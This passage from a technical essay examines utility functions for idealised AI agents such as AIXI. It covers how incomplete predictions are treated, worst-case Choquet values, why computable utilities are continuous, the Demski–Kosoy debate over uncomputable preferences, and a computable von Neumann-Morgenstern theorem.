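- An agent that always chooses action 2 is still there to collect the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). The policy is worth 2 · (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The agent therefore prefers the safe action. But if the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, always choosing action 1 is worth −2 and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that may kill it. If histories never ended, the subtraction would not change the agent's preferences. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied such suicidal agents in 2016. A general utility function lets the designer choose the value of an early end instead of having the reward scale determine it.

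For an optimal policy to exist, Wyeth and Hutter require U to be continuous in a sense that covers finite histories. As a prefix of an infinite history h grows, the utilities of all its continuations, including those that stop, must converge to U(h). (The paper attributes this definition to a topology in which every open set around a finite history contains all its continuations. Taken literally, that would make every continuous utility constant. The definition works if each finite history also counts as an open set on its own.)

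The earlier existence proof carries over with few changes. Finite and infinite histories together form a compact space, which Becher and Grigorieff (2004) regard as the simplest compact space native to computer science. The probability that a history stops after a given prefix depends on only finitely many of the policy's action probabilities, so the expected utilities in the proof are still continuous functions of the policy. A continuous U on this space is bounded, so de Blanc's theorem on unbounded utilities does not apply. As before, upper semicontinuity would be enough for a best policy to exist, and it would let a designer add a bonus for histories that never end.

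### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's actual chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may just be a poor predictor. In their alternative interpretation, something happens next, but the hypothesis gives no information about it. The missing 0.1 could then belong to any continuation of the prefix, so the semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability.

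An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for comparing policies. The *Choquet integral*, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, provides one. For a utility that is never negative, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(U ≥ b) db,

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to histories worth at least b. Missing probability at a prefix counts towards this total only if every continuation of the prefix is worth at least b. The integral therefore equals the lowest expected utility over all distributions in the set, and an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case. To calculate it, one can give each finite history the infimum of U over its infinite continuations and take an ordinary expected value.

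If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation of any prefix gives a reward of 0 forever. The Choquet integral then agrees with the standard value under the death reading. But in the perilous environment, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. An agent that always chooses action 2 is sure to get at least 1 per step, which is worth 1 in total after discounting. It also gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2^(−t), which adds ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

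Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet value of this policy exceeds 2/3. In fact it is 4/3, which reverses the agent's choice:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, if rewards can be 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case, if rewards can be 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling the remaining predictions to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

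The method in the last row, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, in effect ignores hypotheses once they stop predicting. More generally, if the lowest possible reward is m, always choosing action 2 has a worst-case value of 2/3 + 2m/3, which exceeds 1 when m exceeds ½. The agent's choice can therefore depend on whether the designer's list of possible rewards includes a 0 that this environment never gives. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a better-founded form of rescaling may exist.

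### Approximating the best value

The worst-case rule has a computational advantage. A program approximates a number *from below* if it outputs estimates that never decrease and converge to the number. It need not indicate how close the current estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the highest attainable Choquet value from below if U is continuous and non-negative, and if programs can approximate both U and the environment's probabilities from below.

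The reason is that new information can raise a worst-case estimate but never lower it. Running the hypotheses for longer produces more output, so less probability is missing, and the longer prefixes rule out some of the bad continuations. The program can keep improving its estimate for each of a growing list of policies and report the highest estimate so far. This part of the argument does not need U to be upper semicontinuous. For example, it works for the growing prize, whose attainable value of 1 a program can approach from below even though no policy attains it.

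Under the death reading, a program cannot in general approximate the value from below. If all rewards are 0 or negative, the estimates fall as further output from a hypothesis reveals more penalties, so the program can approximate the value from above.

Approximating the best value is also easier than finding the best action. Two actions may have nearly equal values, and a program that has only lower bounds on both cannot determine which is higher. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be *limit computable*, meaning that a program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter (2018) prove in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable. Versions of AIXI that accept any action within ε of the best are. Wyeth and Hutter point out that their own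 result does not improve on this, since those versions need only limit-computable values.

### Why a computable utility is continuous

A utility function U is *computable* if some program takes a history and a rational ε > 0, halts, and outputs a number within ε of the history's utility. The history is on an infinite tape, from which the program can read as much as it likes. Every computable U is continuous:

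1. Run the program on a history h with accuracy ε. It halts after finitely many steps, so it has read at most some first n steps of h.
2. On any other history with the same first n steps, the program reads the same symbols and gives the same output.
3. That output is within ε of both utilities, so they differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, U is continuous at h.

If there are finitely many actions and observations, one can also calculate the step H after which nothing changes U by more than a given amount. The method is to run the program along every branch of the tree of histories until it has halted on all of them. By compactness, this happens after finitely many steps.

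Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 research agenda states that computable utilities are continuous, and a reader proposed a counterexample. Let histories be sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. If a history contains no 2, its utility is s₁/4 + s₂/8 + s₃/16 + …, where sₖ is the k-th digit. If it contains a 2, its utility is ¾. This utility function is discontinuous, because a history of n zeros, then a 2, then more zeros has utility ¾ for every n, while the history of all zeros has utility 0.

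The reader thought U was computable because a finite number of digits always seemed to be enough. Kosoy replied that no program can determine when to stop looking for a 2. Suppose a program with accuracy ¼ reads m zeros and halts. To be right about the all-zero history, it must output a number below ¼. It gives the same output when a 2 comes at step m + 1, although the correct value is then ¾. The reader accepted the correction. A program can still approximate this U from below, by adding up the digits and raising its estimate to ¾ if a 2 appears.

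If an agent's utility function is computable, it is also continuous, which guarantees a best policy and PAC-learnability. Ziegler (2006), in *Real Hypercomputation and Degrees of Discontinuity*, notes that the corresponding fact about functions of real numbers, that computable functions are continuous, is sometimes called the main theorem of recursive analysis.

### Demski's objection

Abram Demski's 2020 post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* treats the same fact as a reason for suspicion. Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, and preferences are a function from worlds to numbers. The function must be computable, since an agent has to be able to use it. This requirement excludes the goal of pressing a button at some time, because a program that looks for the first press never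 halts on the history in which nobody presses the button.

A defender of reductive utility may welcome this, because the procrastination paradox disappears. Demski replies that the preference is intelligible, and that a theory of rational agents should not rule it out merely because no program can evaluate a complete history. In the comments on the post, he adds that he wants to allow every preference that is not exploitable, to avoid excluding values that people have.

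His alternative uses a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent gives probabilities and values directly to events, such as "I press today". No complete worlds have to exist. The values of events must fit together. If A and B cannot both happen, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For the button, suppose the agent initially assigns probability ½ to never pressing, and 2^(−(t+1)) to a first press at step t. After n steps of waiting, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). This is ½ at the start, ⅓ after one step and about one in a thousand after ten. If a press is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0, this probability is the value of the agent's situation. The agent can calculate it exactly without evaluating an infinite history. Pressing now is worth 1, so the agent presses immediately.

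A commenter proposed a simpler repair, which keeps the utility function but allows only two outcomes, "the button gets pressed" and "it does not". Utility is then trivially computable. Demski answered that the agent observes only whether it has pressed the button so far, so its outcomes should include those observations. Under this repair, the agent must also still estimate the probability that the button is ever pressed.

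### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy's review of the post tests the framework at exactly this point. An uncomputable utility causes no trouble if the agent can compute all the expected values it needs, but Kosoy asks how often that happens. In the following environment it does not:

1. At the start, the environment picks a random program by tossing coins, so that a program of ℓ bits has probability 2^(−ℓ).
2. It runs the program. The button goes down at step n if the program halts after exactly n steps.

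The probability of every prefix is computable, because we can run all the relevant programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, which is called *Chaitin's constant*. No program can compute this constant to every desired accuracy. If one could, we could run all programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that had halted until the total was within less than 2^(−100) of the constant. Any program of up to 100 bits that was still running would never halt, because halting would add at least 2^(−100) to the total. The same method for other lengths would solve the halting problem.

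An agent that values the press at 1 therefore cannot always choose correctly between this environment and a sure payoff. With a computable utility, it could calculate the expected value to any accuracy by finding a suitable H and adding up finitely many prefixes. So Demski's calculation depends on the simple probabilities in his example, and an agent that considers every computable environment has to consider Kosoy's as well. There, the agent can approximate the probability of a press from below and accept the gamble once its estimate exceeds the sure payoff, but it can't know in general when to stop refining the estimate and take the sure payoff instead.

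Kosoy also questions the motive for the generalisation. Researchers do not yet understand agents with computable utilities well, and Kosoy finds discontinuous utilities strange, partly because they may leave an agent without a best policy. Demski would accept a bound on the agent's losses in place of a best policy. Both see a problem with defining utility over fundamental physics, because an agent's understanding of physics may change as it learns. Kosoy thinks one can solve this problem while keeping utility functions.

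Demski's preferred version of his view relies on *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. It doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about uncomputable questions, such as whether an agent will ever stop procrastinating. Demski admits that if delay brings some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it. He counts this as an alignment problem and suggests that human feedback might correct it, since a person who sees the agent waiting can object after a finite delay. But relying on feedback gives up the guarantee that continuity provides, and someone has to judge when the agent has waited too long.

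In a later comment, Demski says he set up a false dichotomy for illustration. One can define utility on events and still require it to be computable on histories. He still claims that an uncomputable utility looks less odd if the agent only works with the values of events.

### Goals beyond the computable

Between computable utilities and arbitrary ones there is a scale, the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which sorts functions by how many nested limits a program needs to reach them. The goals from the section on catastrophes fall at different levels:

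- A program can compute whether the agent reaches a target within H steps.
- It can approximate "the agent reaches the target at some time" from below, starting at 0 and switching to 1 on success.
- It can approximate "the catastrophe never happens" from above, starting at 1 and switching to 0 on failure.
- "The agent returns to its base infinitely often" needs two limits. For each m, a program can approximate from below whether there are at least m returns, and m must then go to infinity.

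A goal that can be approximated from below is lower semicontinuous, and one that can be approximated from above is upper semicontinuous. In a computable environment, approximation of the goal from below lets the agent approximate its highest attainable value from below, while approximation of the goal from above guarantees that a best policy exists. Computable goals are the only kind for which both guarantees always hold.

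Wyeth and Hutter plan to study utilities at higher levels of the hierarchy. In June 2026, Wyeth announced a paper with Hutter that provides some of the tools, in the post *the arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*. AIXI's value function combines an uncomputable prior with sums and products of real numbers, and the paper helps determine the level of such a combination. Wyeth describes the project as technical groundwork for studying AIXI.

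### Preferences that a program can list

So far we have started from a utility function and asked whether a program can compute it. Lopez-Wild (2025), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, starts from preferences instead. The classical theorem guarantees that suitable preferences over gambles have a utility function, but gives no general method for calculating it. Since people, animals and algorithms are probably all computable agents, Lopez-Wild asks when their preferences have a computable utility function.

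The answer is to strengthen the first axiom. Call a gamble simple if it has finitely many outcomes, all from a fixed countable list, with rational probabilities. The list must contain outcomes arbitrarily close to every possible one. For histories, it could contain those that end in endless waiting. Preferences are *computably continuous* if they are continuous and a program can, for any simple gamble, enumerate small regions of the space of gambles that together make up the set of strictly better gambles, and do the same for the strictly worse ones. If such preferences are also complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the Archimedean axiom, they have a computable utility function.

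We construct the utility function from comparisons. We choose two simple gambles, R and a better one S, and give them the values 0 and 1, so a mixture that yields S with probability q and R otherwise has value q. To find the utility of a history ranked between R and S, we search the lists for mixtures that are worse than the history and mixtures that are better, which confines its utility to an ever smaller interval. An observer who can only consult the agent's preferences can work out its utility function the same way.

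Lopez-Wild proves the converse for spaces that are compact in a way that a program can verify. When the sets of possible actions and observations are finite, histories form such a space, so preferences over them have a computable utility if and only if they satisfy these axioms.

The preference "press at least once" fails the criterion on one side only. A program can list every gamble that is better than a coin toss between pressing immediately and never pressing, because a probability of pressing above ½ shows up within finitely many steps. It cannot list every gamble that is worse, because no finite prefix of "never press" rules out a later press. Demski's objection therefore applies to the axiom as much as to the utility function. A person can hold this preference and state it in a sentence, even though no program could list all the gambles they would reject in favour of the coin toss.

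The theorem takes the probabilities in each gamble as given. Lopez-Wild leaves open whether a similar result holds for Savage's theorem, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices, but has since proved a computable theorem for the probabilities alone, starting from judgements that one event is more likely than another.
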